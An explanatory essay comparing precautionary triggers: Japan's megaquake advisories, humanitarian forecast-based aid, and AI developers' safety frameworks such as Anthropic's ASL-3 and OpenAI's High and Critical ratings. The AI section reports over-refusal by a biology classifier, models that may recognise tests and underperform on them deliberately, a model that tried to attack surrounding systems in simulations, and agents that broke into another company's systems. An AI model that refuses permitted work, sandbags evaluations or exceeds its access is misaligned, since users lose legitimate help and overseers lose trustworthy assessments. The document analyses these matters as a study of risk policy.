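Shinji Toda and two colleagues made a similar argument in Temblor's *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* (2024). Earthquakes of about magnitude 7 recur in that area roughly every 30 years, probably without causing megaquakes, and the 7.1 shock was likely too far from the historic ruptures to bring them much closer to failure.

Ishibashi adds that no earthquake off Miyazaki has preceded a Nankai megaquake since at least the seventeenth century. This record neither refutes nor supports the official figure. At one every 30 years, there would have been about 13 of these earthquakes in 400 years, and if each had a 0.42% chance of leading to a megaquake within a week, there was a 95% chance that none would. The geological objection is stronger because it gives a reason to expect this area to differ from the worldwide average.

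Hirata replies that the worldwide records do show a higher chance of a second large earthquake, although the figure varies with the catalogue, distances and times that researchers choose. An advisory is meant to get people ready to leave immediately if a tsunami warning comes, and he stresses that it isn't a prediction. That purpose doesn't require a precise probability, but it does require a higher risk than usual. If Toda is right about Miyazaki, the week after the August earthquake was barely more dangerous than any other.

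The fixed threshold of moment magnitude 7.0 also produces odd results. In January 2025 another earthquake struck close to the site of the August one. The panel put its magnitude at 6.7, and JMA announced that the likelihood of a megaquake had not risen. On 25 June 2026 JMA issued no northern advisory after an earthquake off Iwate that was reported as magnitude 7.2. Moment magnitude is a separate scale, on which the earthquake measured 6.8, according to 韓 (2026), in *日本岩手縣海域4.7級地震*. Ishibashi finds it physically implausible that an earthquake of 7.0 raises the danger and one of 6.7 doesn't. He is right about the physics, but any fixed trigger needs a cut-off. JMA could avoid the contradiction by saying that the January earthquake raised the risk too little to justify an advisory.

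Ishibashi also considers the higher-level warning unnecessary. After a magnitude 8 earthquake, JMA would issue tsunami warnings within about three minutes, while the panel would need at least two hours, and the other half of the trough might rupture sooner than that. Hirata agrees that people on the coast should already be evacuating by the time the panel finishes. The warning could still help persuade those most at risk not to go home after the first tsunami has passed.

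Ishibashi's broadest complaint is that special notices for one region make the rest of the country seem safe. The Noto Peninsula offers some support for this. Before an earthquake there in 2007, Yoshihiro Hiramatsu, a seismologist at nearby Kanazawa University, worried that publicity about a fault near Kanazawa was giving people on the peninsula the impression that they faced little risk. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the peninsula on 1 January 2024. The government singles out the Nankai Trough and the northern trenches because it considers large earthquakes there both likely and exceptionally damaging. Ishibashi would replace the Nankai notices with a national earthquake preparedness week. Fukuwa answers that people can't stay alert all the time, and that an advisory prompts them to imagine the earthquake and prepare for it. Ishibashi rejects this argument if the evidence for higher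 risk is weak, because the government would then be using science as a pretext for a drill.

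## Humanitarian aid released by forecast triggers

Japan issues its megaquake notices at a fixed threshold, but it mostly asks people to take precautions at their own expense. Some aid agencies instead arrange funding in advance. They agree which forecast will trigger the funding, what the money will pay for and who will do the work, and a fund releases the money once the forecast crosses the threshold. They call this anticipatory action or forecast-based financing. *Weathering the storm* (2026), by the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, counts 57 WFP activations since 2019, 11 of them ahead of cyclones.

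Relief agencies usually raise most of their money after a disaster, when donors can see the damage. Forecasters began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in 2010, but donors had never agreed how bad a forecast had to be before they would pay. Much of the aid came only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011, and about 258,000 people died in the crisis.

### Writing an early action protocol

Red Cross and Red Crescent societies set out their triggers in an early action protocol. The protocol also lists the actions to take and gives each society access to money that the movement's emergency fund has set aside (PreventionWeb, *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action*).

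Planners first decide how much harm justifies a response. They compare the damage from past disasters with where people live and how vulnerable they are to find the wind speed or river level at which losses become severe. For cyclones, the Mozambique Red Cross chose a threshold of 120 km/h sustained winds at landfall, according to Anticipation Hub, an online platform for people who work on such schemes. Protocols generally cover events expected about once in five years or less often, because paying for every ordinary flood would soon exhaust the fund.

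The planners then test the proposed trigger on past forecasts. For each date in the archive, they check whether the trigger would have led to activation and whether the disaster followed, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. The archive is usually short, so the hit rate is uncertain. Twenty years of forecasts will contain about four floods of a size expected once every five years. A trigger that would have led to activation before three of them has a hit rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 99%.

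Aid agencies that act on forecasts also have to decide what counts as a false alarm. The Uganda Red Cross, which adopted the method early, considered how long each measure stays useful. If water-purification tablets last a household 30 days, a flood that arrives on day 20 counts as a hit, even if the forecast was for day five. Sandbags that people remove after a week would need a more precise forecast.

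A trigger's probability threshold and lead time have to suit the actions it releases. In Madagascar, preparations begin when at least one of three forecasting centres gives a more than 50% chance that a tropical storm or something stronger will make landfall within seven days (GIScience's *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Madagascar* reproduces the wording). Because one centre is enough, the trigger will catch more storms than a rule requiring all three to agree, but it will also produce more false alarms. A false alarm at this stage costs little money because the expensive work waits for a second trigger closer to landfall.

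The actions and their budget are set before any storm forms. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) pays to stockpile supplies locally long in advance and releases more money up to 72 hours before impact, according to IFRC's *Red Cross officially activates anticipatory actions ahead cyclone Chalane Mozambique* (2020). A protocol with a three-day trigger shouldn't include an action that takes four days, and there may be less time than planned. When Cyclone Jude approached in March 2025, the Mozambique Red Cross had little more than 24 hours to work in the threatened communities, as Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society activates its early action protocol for cyclones* reports.

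Finally, the protocol needs a rule for stopping. Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar* describes the Malagasy Red Cross's rule, under which staff reassess the forecast between 24 and 48 hours before expected landfall. If the cyclone has changed course and nobody has yet mobilised the communities, staff can halt the distribution and return the goods to the warehouse. Once people have heard that help is coming, the Red Cross goes ahead, because cancelling could cause social tension. The rule settles in advance when a programme that has started can still be called off without much loss, a question that American officials in 1976 and British officials in 2009 had left open.

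The sums released can be small. In February 2026, the Malagasy Red Cross activated only part of its protocol for Gezani, with a budget of 38,480 Swiss francs to help 7,300 people, or about five francs per person (IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation* (2026)).

### Moving the threshold

The Red Cross first activated Mozambique's protocol on 28 December 2020, two days before the storm Chalane was due to arrive. Chalane came ashore near Beira as a severe tropical storm, a class in which sustained winds stay just below 120 km/h, so this was a false activation by the protocol's definition.

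A stricter trigger might have prevented it. Suppose that wind forecasts for Mozambique are about as accurate as those for the Atlantic, where three-day forecasts are off by around 28 km/h on average, and that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The table compares the real trigger with a hypothetical one that requires a forecast of 150 km/h.

| Forecast wind needed | Chance of activating for a storm of 110 km/h | Chance of missing a cyclone of 130 km/h |
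|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 39% | 39% |
| 150 km/h | 13% | 72% |

The higher threshold cuts false activations for storms like Chalane by two-thirds, but it misses nearly three-quarters of the moderate cyclones the protocol is meant for. Planners could instead keep the 120 km/h threshold and wait for the one-day forecast, whose average error in the Atlantic is about 19 km/h. Both figures in the first row would then fall to 33%. This modest improvement would leave two fewer days to prepare, and a society that needs three days to reach villages and secure roofs couldn't use the one-day forecast.

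Less than four weeks after Chalane, Cyclone Eloise struck the same part of the coast with winds of about 140 km/h. Anything from the first activation that people could still use could help them during Eloise, which is why false alarms should be counted over the whole period a measure remains usable.

### Cash before the flood in Bangladesh

The activation whose results have been studied most closely took place along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh in July 2020. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step trigger, with both steps tied to a gauging station at Bahadurabad.

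The first step required a forecast, made ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed its once-in-five-years flow of 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days running. Forecasts met that condition on 4 July, and WFP began telephoning households on existing lists of poor families to check their details. The second step required the five-day forecast to put the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met that condition on 11 July, which committed WFP to paying.

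The first payments went out on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the station. Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food, through the mobile-money service bKash. WFP paid 23,434 households in all, more than half of them on the first day. Floods peak at different times in different villages, and on average the money arrived seven days before the local peak. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same UN fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

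WFP didn't choose recipients at random, which would have been hard to arrange in a week. But it had time to contract only bKash, one of the country's 16 mobile-money companies, so families without a working bKash account got nothing, even though they were on the same lists and lived in the same villages as recipients. Pople and colleagues used these families as the comparison group. Ten to twelve weeks later, they surveyed by telephone 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it hadn't.

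Children had eaten three meals the day before in about 84% of households that were sent the transfer, compared with 80% of those that were not. Life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 2.4 with the transfer, which is still very low, and 2.0 without it. Households that were sent the money were more likely to have moved their livestock to safety before the peak (21% against 17%) and lost somewhat fewer possessions, animals and crops. The transfer had no clear effect on how much people borrowed, whether they worked for wages, or what adults ate at that point.

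A smaller survey five months after the floods asked people to recall July. In the comparison group, 29% said an adult had gone a whole day without eating, and households sent the cash were 62% less likely to report this. By the time of this survey, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, though adults in the households sent the cash were eating better.

The comparison group is the weak point. Families with a working account may differ from those without one in ways that help them through a flood. The two groups looked alike on most measures, apart from slightly more schooling among those paid, but nobody had surveyed them before the flood. The payment dates offer a partial check. Households paid on 30 July, after the flood had peaked in most villages, took hardly any more precautions than the comparison group, as expected if the cash enabled people to prepare.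 But their losses were at least as low as those of households paid on 14 July. Money that arrived after the peak can't have helped them move animals to safety, though it might have helped them feed the animals afterwards. If the late payments didn't reduce losses, the paid families would have lost less even without the cash.

The study also could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of being warned. Only 60% of the comparison group had received any flood warning, and an unexpected payment from WFP may have served as one. If so, a text message would have achieved part of the result at almost no cost.

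### Trials of early and late cash

The Bangladesh study compared early cash with no cash, but an agency usually has to choose between early and late payment. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either within days of the flood or at least a month later.

A few weeks after the flood, before the second group had been paid, the early group had a food consumption score about 2% higher, relied less on measures such as skipping meals, and reported less depression and more satisfaction with life. Most of the differences vanished once both groups had been paid, and they stayed small in the last survey. Christian and colleagues call this a pure gain for the early group, because it was better off sooner and never fell behind. That seems right, but the gain was somewhat better conditions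 for a month or two. The early cash didn't lead to more investment or lasting changes in earnings.

A trial during a drought in Niger had a similar result. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) compared large payments before the lean season, the hungry months ahead of the harvest, with the usual payments during it. People who received the early money were better off before and during the lean season but not afterwards, and their livelihoods hadn't changed. CGIAR's *Acting before disaster strikes* reports that households in northeast Nigeria that received money before a flood took more precautions and invested more in productive assets than those that received it after the peak.

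Not every trial has favoured earlier aid. In an older trial in Niger, the Irish charity Concern Worldwide started its seasonal payments two months early to try to reduce acute malnutrition among young children. Families had more food for a while, but there was no evidence that the earlier start reduced malnutrition.

These trials measure the value of speed more than the value of forecasting. In Nepal, even the "early" group received its money after the water had peaked. Both groups in the Christian trial were chosen before the flood, so the trial couldn't show how much aid an agency misdirects by relying on a forecast instead of waiting to see who was flooded. ALNAP, a network that collects humanitarian evaluations, says this trade-off between speed and precision still needs evidence.

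### Malawi and the wrong maize

A fixed trigger can also fail to activate when disaster strikes. In 2015 Malawi's government bought drought insurance for the coming growing season, for a premium of about $4.7 million, from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments against disasters. The insurer relies on a model, Africa RiskView, rather than field inspections. The model uses rainfall data to estimate how far crops fall short of the water they need and how many people will be affected as a result. The policy pays if the estimated number of people affected is high enough.

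A severe drought followed. The government declared a national emergency in April 2016, and a month later WFP estimated that 6.5 million Malawians, more than a third of the population, were going hungry, according to climatechange.ie's *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. But the model estimated that the drought had affected few people, so the policy paid nothing.

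Investigators attributed this to the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. According to African Risk Capacity, many farmers had switched in recent years to a 90-day variety, and the season's rain had come in a pattern that was especially bad for it.

For example, suppose that both kinds of maize need the same amount of water every day, that rain meets this need except during one 30-day dry spell, and that the policy pays when a crop misses at least 30% of its water. A 130-day crop caught by the dry spell misses 30 days of water out of 130, or 23%, so the policy doesn't pay. A 90-day crop misses 30 out of 90, or 33%, so the policy pays, even though the rainfall data are identical and accurate in both cases.

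After African Risk Capacity corrected the crop in its model, the result came much closer to what people in Malawi could see. The insurer agreed to pay $8 million, or about $1.20 per person for 6.5 million people. Financial Afrik's *Le Malawi reçoit un décaissement d'un montant de 8 millions de dollars* (2016) reported in mid-November that the money was expected at the end of the month, seven months after the government had declared the emergency.

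In *The wrong model for resilience*, the charity ActionAid called the policy an attempt to help that "failed abysmally", and criticised the data and the process as well as the model. The insurer rejected the findings and said, in a statement reported by VOA, that it had worked closely with Malawian technical experts to adapt the model. It considered the software sound and one assumption wrong. Knowing which part failed helps engineers repair the model, but it did not help the government, which had paid its premium and needed food in April.

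Basis risk is insurers' term for the gap between what an index measures and what people suffer. Better rainfall measurements can't eliminate it, because it also depends on which crop farmers planted, how much grain was left from the year before, and what food cost. Malawi had also had a poor harvest in 2015, which no one could have detected from the following season's rainfall.

Tests on past events may not expose this kind of error either. A model that assumed long-season maize might have matched earlier droughts quite well, because farmers grew more of it then. The trigger became wrong as they changed what they planted, and nobody noticed until it was needed. One safeguard is to vary the assumptions before signing and see whether the result changes. GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk partnership run by the World Bank, tried this on Africa RiskView, including its treatment of maize in Malawi,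 but only after the dispute. It described the work as a first step towards fuller studies.

### A winter that was mostly mild

A dzud is an extreme winter that kills large numbers of livestock in Mongolia. Before one winter, aid workers gave herders cash because forecasters expected extreme conditions across a region where researchers were running a trial. *From forecasts to action* (2026), from the German economic research institute RWI, reports that only one-third of the region had extreme weather, so the activation was false for many recipients.

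*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* (Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert, 2025) measured the effects of the cash an average of seven months later. It found no significant effect across all the herders, who included fairly wealthy ones. Among those who started with smaller herds, the cash led to larger herds, more investment in them, and more home-produced meat and milk for the family. The effects didn't differ detectably between places with harsh and mild winters. This suggests that money sent to poor herders on a wrong forecast still helped them, though it doesn't prove that the effects were equal.

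This result also weakens the case for using a forecast. If the cash helps poor herders about as much in a mild winter as in a severe one, an agency could give it to them every year. The result supports choosing recipients by poverty at least as much as by weather.

Agencies like measures of this kind and call them "no-regret" actions. The cost-loss rule explains the preference. Suppose a measure costs $100 and is worth $150 to a household if the flood comes. If it is worthless otherwise, the flood must be at least 67% likely for the measure to pay. If it is still worth $70 in a dry year, the break-even probability *p* is where

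$$150p + 70(1-p) = 100$$

which gives 37.5%. The same forecast can then justify cash well before it justifies a measure that is useful only in a flood. Pople and colleagues make this point about Bangladesh, where the transfers would have gone to poor families even if the river had stayed low.

Most measures called "no-regret" are low-regret, meaning that little is lost if the disaster does not happen. If a measure were worth its full cost even without a disaster, the agency should have taken it already, without waiting for a trigger. Stronger measures, such as evacuating people or slaughtering weak animals before a dzud (a severe winter that kills livestock), can prevent far greater losses than a small payment can, but they do real harm if the forecast is wrong. An agency judged mainly on its false activations will tend to choose the milder measures, even when stronger ones would prevent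 more losses.

### Automatic release and human judgement

The best argument for a fixed trigger is that nobody needs courage to use it. A relief official who asks for money before a flood risks looking foolish, a government may not want to admit to a food crisis before an election, and donors can always ask for one more assessment. With a protocol, they all settle when to release aid months earlier, before they know whose district will flood. Before Hurricane Katrina, by contrast, no forecast obliged the US Secretary of Homeland Security to activate his catastrophe plan, and he never did.

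Other agencies can also prepare around a trigger that they know. The Mongolian Red Cross based its trigger largely on the government's map of dzud risk. Munguntuya Sharavnyambuu, a manager there, said in an Anticipation Hub briefing that this had won the trust of other agencies, which were ready to respond once they heard that the Red Cross would activate. A known trigger also lets a fund work out how much money it needs. A fund that backs 50 protocols that should each activate once in five years needs enough for about ten activations a year, or twenty if loose triggers double that rate. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), which examined the federation's simplified protocols, lists false activation rates among the risks to their finances.

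Malawi's experience is the case against fixed triggers. Farmers, district officials and WFP all knew that people were going hungry, but the drought insurance policy didn't take their knowledge into account. Fixing a trigger also doesn't remove politics entirely, because the argument moves to the choice of crop, gauge or threshold, which fewer people follow. The insurer was right to use its discretion and recalculate the payment after the drought. But if the parties can revise a trigger once they know the outcome, the other countries in the insurance pool have less certainty.

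Many schemes now combine numerical thresholds with a decision by officials. In Mozambique, activating the UN's cyclone plan requires both meeting the thresholds and confirmation from the government's Technical Council for Disaster Management and Risk Reduction, according to Anticipation Hub's *Governments and UN agencies act ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar*. Officials can therefore reject a faulty forecast, but waiting for their confirmation could bring back the delay that the thresholds were meant to prevent. This apparently didn't happen with Gezani, as the national disaster institute issued its declaration on 9 February 2026, four days before expected landfall. The Mozambique Red Cross then carried out selected no-regret actions from its own protocol (Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society implements anticipatory actions ahead of the impacts*).

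The World Bank's *Responding faster to droughts with satellites and adaptive social protection in Niger* reports that the government used its judgement to add to the response released by a satellite trigger. It decided to extend monthly payments to two more districts, where the same index of crop water was the lowest in the country. About 15,400 households stood to benefit. Officials who can add to an automatic response but not block it can't cause a missed activation by hesitating, but they can still cause false ones. Somebody has to pay for those, so a scheme like this needs a reserve that the trigger doesn't control. Such a reserve could have helped Malawi in April 2016, while the insurer was still finding out what the country's farmers had planted.

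## AI developers' precautionary safeguards

Aid agencies can test a flood trigger against decades of past floods, but companies that build artificial intelligence have no record of AI catastrophes to test against. Some of them still restrict a new model before anyone has done serious harm with it. Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) have done this several times since 2025. They had no evidence that the models were dangerous enough to need the restrictions, but their tests couldn't rule this out.

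### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for its most capable models. In it, the company lists capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests new models against the thresholds and adds safeguards to any model that reaches one. Some safeguards prevent misuse. For example, smaller AI systems called classifiers check conversations and block dangerous ones. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without restrictions.

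The companies choose their capability thresholds for the harm that could follow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer made the equivalent decision in 2025, choosing between numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline and ASL-3 was the next level.

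AI developers' safeguard policies began as voluntary promises, although some laws now require large developers to publish them. The policies' thresholds, like the emergency action levels at a nuclear plant, depend on the condition of the source of the hazard rather than on a forecast of casualties. But no regulator approved the thresholds, and the company that sets a threshold usually also runs the tests for it.

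### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the higher safety level unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold for it. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted lighter protection, much as the American catastrophe plan of 2004 put it on anyone who wanted to withhold help.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, though it said it had not determined whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided that its previous model didn't need ASL-3, but it began preparing the safeguards because it expected that a later model might. It wanted to test them before they were essential.

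The safeguards against misuse covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were aimed more at extended help with making a weapon than at single facts that anyone could look up. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that stored the weights. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit was ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, which would give staff time to notice.

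Anthropic's plan also allowed it to remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Its planning for the next level, ASL-4, was less complete. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before any model reached ASL-3, but it dropped that promise in a later version of the policy and had published no definition when Opus 4 came out.

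OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the model as High in biology, that is, as a model that might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The model outscored 80% of biologists with doctorates on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but it did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory procedures.

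OpenAI argued that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that small gains add up. A company that only compared each model with the one before could cross the threshold without ever seeing a change big enough to act on. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he couldn't say for sure that it was dangerous.

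The safeguards themselves are hard for outsiders to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent review of the system card, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had implemented its High security standard. The review also criticized the standard as too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that OpenAI had implemented it.

### The first High rating for cyber attacks

OpenAI expected its models to become dangerous in cybersecurity next. Their best score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. That month, OpenAI wrote that it expected a model to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity soon. It later said it was planning as though every new model might cross it.

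In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first to be High in cybersecurity. A High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision with "canary" thresholds on three tests: expert hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step break-ins on a simulated network. A High model would pass all three, so failing any of them was evidence that a model wasn't High. But the simulated network had no active defenders and the puzzles covered only isolated skills, so passing all three meant only that OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model was High.

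GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with a web application test. It scored 87% on that test, and its successor scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the improvement amounted to about three more successes in 102 attempts and could easily have been luck. OpenAI also considered the simulated break-ins when deciding how to treat the new model, but a small difference near a cut-off can evidently help change such a decision, just as a difference of 0.3 in an earthquake's magnitude determines whether Japan issues an advisory.

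The public could easily have thought this precaution meant that OpenAI had confirmed these capabilities in GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but the company wrote in the model's system card that it couldn't be certain the model had them.

### Astra, from possible to Critical

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is much more demanding. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

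| Date, 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and pauses internal work on it that doesn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
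| September | OpenAI releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra, with its advanced cyber abilities restricted |
| 27 October | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that is also Critical, to its paying users |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its August conclusion after a few days of tests, the night before announcing it. The new controls isolated Astra from networks and tools, and monitors checked its written reasoning for risky plans. OpenAI paused training partly because of the Astra forecast and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July.

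OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a smaller trigger of the same kind. If a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This tells staff what to do when they are still unsure, an instruction federal staff lacked after Hurricane Katrina.

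The rule for halting a whole model's development is weaker. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has *specified* safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A company could write those specifications in a few days, long before the safeguards worked. OpenAI went further in August by keeping many Astra projects paused until they had moved to more secure systems, which the rule might not have required.

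OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the Critical designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor on the new test, during which it also used two zero-days (flaws not yet known to the software's developer). In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

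The definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, but the published evidence covers only a few, so OpenAI still had to generalise from a small sample. Its August forecast nevertheless looks sound, because 25 days later OpenAI judged that the danger it had been unable to rule out was real. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

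A model rated Critical can still be sold. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Within two months it was selling Terra, with Astra's protections, for half the price of the model Terra replaced. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By November OpenAI also required safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage, and said that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

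### From a test score to a catastrophe

A test score is several steps away from harm. For misuse, the chain is roughly:

$$\text{chance of harm} = \text{chance the model is capable} \times \text{chance someone tries} \times \text{chance its help makes them succeed}$$

Suppose safeguards cost $250 million and would prevent $250 billion of losses from a biological attack that would otherwise succeed. They are worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 0.1%, the cost-loss threshold. If there is a 30% chance that the model is capable enough, a 10% chance that someone then tries to use it for an attack, and a 5% chance that the attack succeeds because of the model's help, the chance of harm is 0.15% and the safeguards are worthwhile. If the last figure were 2%, the chance of harm would be 0.06% and the safeguards wouldn't be worthwhile, even though the model's test results would be the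 same.

The calculation also puts a number on "cannot rule out". With the first set of numbers, the company should apply the safeguards unless it is at least 80% sure that the model isn't capable, because a 20% chance of capability gives exactly the 0.1% threshold. Neither company has published such a figure for the decisions above, so "cannot rule out" could mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and critics can't check whether a company applied the same standard from one decision to the next.

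Tests also stop being informative once models do too well on them. By July 2025 every model in OpenAI's comparison, including one from 2024, beat the average human score on a virology test, so passing it no longer separated a dangerous model from a harmless one. A perfect score on ExploitBench has the same problem. A low score isn't conclusive either, because better tools or prompts might reveal abilities that the testers missed.

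Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's automated audits in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills would make the severity forecast too low. Recognising a test also affects the results of behaviour tests. In one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra's predecessor tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved or may have been better at recognising the test.

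The companies know least about attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is a reason to take the second term in the formula seriously, but it doesn't show how many others try or whether those scientists would have succeeded. OpenAI's High threshold describes novices, whereas these users were trained scientists, who may need less help from a model and be able to do more with it.

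### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct test of the last step is a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet.

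Of the participants with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those without it. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. In relative terms, AI might have cut the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it.

The trial was too small to find even a large effect on such a rare outcome. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have required over 600 participants. The individual tasks were more informative, and the AI group did better on four of the five. With AI, 69% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range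 of 0.74 to 2.62.

These results are evidence against the strongest fears about those models, since AI clearly didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. They don't show that applying safeguards in 2025 was wrong, because even a small chance of the models helping a rare attacker was enough to justify that decision. Seven biosecurity experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months, and that the real threat was a resourceful novice who persisted. A trial of ordinary volunteers measures how the average novice performs and may not include anyone like that.

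The models were also out of date when the results appeared. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had claimed that Claude Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. This is based on the company's own assessments. No published trial of novices in a laboratory appears to have tested a model from 2026.

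### Forecasts of capability that were too low

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, subject experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records gave it a 2.3% chance. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. In a later survey by the same institute, the median biosecurity expert didn't expect AI to match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. An OpenAI model had already done so by the time the results came out in 2025.

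The same experts estimated that this capability would raise the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%. The capability arrived sooner than they had forecast, but they may have overestimated the harm it would cause, because the novice trial suggests that a high test score can exaggerate how much a model helps in a real laboratory.

This supports preparing safeguards early more than any particular estimate of deaths. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that expects a capability in 2030 won't have them ready if it arrives in 2025. Developers' short-range forecasts have been better than the experts' long-range ones. OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity less than three months after predicting that one would soon reach that level, although it also decided when the prediction had come true.

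Probably no one will ever be able to tell which of these activations were false, because if no attack happens, the safeguards may have stopped one or there may have been none to stop. Japan's advisories don't have this problem, because preparations such as checking a torch don't affect whether an earthquake happens.

### What the precautions cost

Much of the burden of these safeguards has fallen on users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, passing them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped halfway through harmless tasks.

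In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. It said the new version still generally caught harmful requests and those with both peaceful and military uses. By that standard, roughly 85% or more of the biology questions blocked at launch were false alarms. Most did little harm, since the user still got an answer from a good model. Professional biologists were harmed more, because Fable 5 remained unusable for drug development. Anthropic's alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months, which would have made everyone else wait too.

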